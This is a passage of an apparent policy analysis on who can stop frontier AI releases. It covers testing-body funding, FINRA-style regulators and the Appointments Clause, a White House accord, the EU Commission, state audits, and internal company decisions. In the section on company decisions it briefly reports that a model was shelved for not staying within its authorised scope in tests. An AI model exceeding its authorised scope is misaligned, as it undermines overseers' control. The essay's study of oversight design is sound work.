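Companies have more influence over a testing body if they can withhold its funding. If five developers each volunteer a fifth of the budget, one that dislikes a test result can threaten to withdraw its share. A law that fixes the fees and makes them compulsory removes that threat. A reactor operator, for example, can't punish the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by refusing to pay its fees.

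Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work into three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as safe. Companies would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. The proposal resembles Laffont and Martimort's separate inspectors and has a similar weakness, because the same few experts might move between all three jobs and the companies.

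Even an evaluator with secure funding can examine only what companies let it see. Today companies grant access one release at a time, under agreements that restrict what evaluators may disclose. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. They also think the science of testing is too immature to certify a particular model with confidence, so they would certify a company's safety procedures instead. A body that took this advice could not yet run the compulsory pass-or-fail test Hassabis has in mind.

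### Is a private regulator constitutional?

FINRA can drive a broker out of business, although it is a private corporation and the President doesn't appoint its officials. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that this violates the Appointments Clause, the Constitution's rule for appointing federal officers. Zac Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in court. If he is right about FINRA, an AI regulator built the same way would be unlawful too.

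FINRA has survived such challenges so far. In a case that began in 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to temporarily block FINRA. The judge reasoned that the Appointments Clause claim could succeed only if the government permanently controlled FINRA, which it does not. Another objection is that Congress may not give public power to a private body, but the judge found that FINRA probably works under the SEC's authority. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would have to be independent enough to count as private while still being supervised closely enough to count as subordinate to the government.

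FINRA also argues that Congress has long delegated some authority to private organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023). But this history is of limited help on the hardest question for AI, which is whether a private body may keep a company's main product off the market.

In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the merits of the case. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, FINRA then changed its rules, and a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. These rulings suggest that an AI body could test models and recommend a halt, but that a government agency should review the halt before it takes effect. The agency would have to work quickly if the model were already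 in use.

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) argues that close government supervision could defeat the purpose of self-regulation, because it brings the procedures and delays that a private body was supposed to avoid. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William Douglas, wanted stock exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a "shotgun" behind the door. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency came to supervise the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions much more closely.

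After *Slaughter*, close SEC supervision would also give the President more control over the AI body. That might help the body survive a constitutional challenge but would make it less independent.

Kevin Frazier would instead create several private bodies, each supervised by a federal agency that knows the field. One might test models for hacking risks and another for biological risks. Private experts would write standards and run tests, but decisions to suspend a model would stay with an agency or need its prompt approval.

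Specialist bodies may know more, but they don't check each other's work. If a model needs approval from three of them, each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, they will refuse 27 per cent of safe models, the same share as a three-member board that must approve unanimously. But they will let through far more dangerous models than the board would, because only one of them examines the relevant danger. A model that is dangerous in only one field will pass all three 8.1 per cent of the time, barely better than the 10 per cent for a single body. Frazier proposes provisional certificates and deadlines for agency review to limit the harm from wrongful refusals.

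He also wants evaluators to compete, but admits that developers could then look for the most lenient one. To address this, he proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, set a minimum standard for all evaluators.

### The White House accord

In September the administration chose something much lighter. On the 29th, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company promised to adopt:

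- controls on what its models can do during training and use
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of its board.

The company designs the controls, employs the team and hires the auditor, and the committee belongs to its board, so the four checks are not independent. If all four rely on the company's data, and 5 per cent of faults never show up in those data, together they will miss at least 5 per cent of faults. Four independent checks that each missed 10 per cent of faults would together miss only one in 10,000.

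It is also unclear whether any layer could stop a release against management's wishes. Crowell & Moring describes the board committee as overseeing the checks and receiving reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the committee would enforce repairs, but these could come after release.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel testimony and documents. That would give outsiders information that the accord leaves with the companies.

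The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A slowdown coordinated by a body authorised by Congress would probably be safer legally. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make some of the accord's promises mandatory.

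Nobody can yet judge how well the accord works. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates, according to the White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. The first useful evidence would be an audit that found a serious fault, along with a record of the company's response.

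### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Ferguson; Emil Michael, the technology chief at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

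The force's four leaders have no announced power as a group to halt or approve a model. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, but that authority comes from his other job. The force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. Its leaders come from different agencies and could in theory correct each other's mistakes, but they all answer to a President who has made light regulation his policy. The force will consult AI companies, among others, so it may depend on them for much of its technical information.

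### The European Commission and national authorities

European law is much clearer about who may stop a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

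A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so the EU has concentrated the right to halt a model but left the right to release it with each company. For models that run on the developer's computers, this arrangement resembles the American one during the Fable suspension, except that the EU's has a published legal basis. An order to withdraw a model with downloadable weights may come too late, because people may already have copied them.

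The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, and can decide by a majority of 14. National governments propose the members, and the European Parliament can approve or dismiss them only as a group. The Commission's president can make an individual member resign but can't choose the replacement alone. Capturing the members one by one would therefore be hard. A company might do better to influence the staff who test its model and draft the decision. Critics accused AI companies of doing this with the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it isn't yet clear whether the Commission will use them against a popular model.

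National authorities mainly supervise AI products, such as hiring software, while the European Commission supervises the general-purpose models underlying them. Poland chose a single authority and France chose 14, but the number of bodies doesn't by itself determine how dispersed decision rights are. If each French body decides alone on products in its own sector, a firm may need to satisfy only one, while Poland's single authority is designed as a commission with several members.

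France's approach uses regulators who already know their sectors, but some of them may have close ties to the firms they regulate. A product that spans two sectors may need to satisfy two bodies, which makes wrongful refusals more likely. Poland's approach avoids this problem, but a captured authority would affect every sector. Comparing how the two countries handle similar products would be a useful test of the two approaches once both countries have decided enough cases.

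### Audits in Illinois and California

American states have mostly worked on getting better information. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reports. A regulator can learn from an audit that a model is dangerous, but acting on that finding requires separate authority.

A register of approved auditors can keep out incompetent ones without making the rest independent. If a company can choose any auditor on the list and replace one who writes a harsh report, it needs only one lenient auditor. This is similar to letting any one of several members approve a release. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors to companies, or by making companies explain publicly why they changed auditors. The two states' rules are too recent to show whether audits lead companies to delay or change their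 models.

### Who can stop a release inside a company

For now, the developer's own staff usually have the most authority over a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account of a Wall Street Journal report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a group of staff advisers makes a recommendation, management decides, and a safety committee of the board can overrule management. Either management or the committee can therefore stop a release on its own, but the advisers cannot, although they may know the most about the test results.

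This arrangement puts the decision close to the specific knowledge that Jensen and Meckling considered hard to transfer. But OpenAI loses revenue whenever it holds back a safe model, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous one. Its managers and directors therefore have an incentive to release too often. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that they resisted it at least once, though fear of regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity may have helped.

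A company's restraint also does little to restrain its competitors. If four developers each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently misjudges 10 per cent of such models as safe, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will release its model. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. The profit motive makes it worse, because once one developer has released its model, the others lose revenue by waiting and protect the public less than before.

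Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they consider stopping a release and decide against it. A similar lack of information limits research on the SEC's enforcement. The AI companies could provide this information by publishing, for each model they test, the serious faults they found, who wanted to stop the release and who made the final decision.
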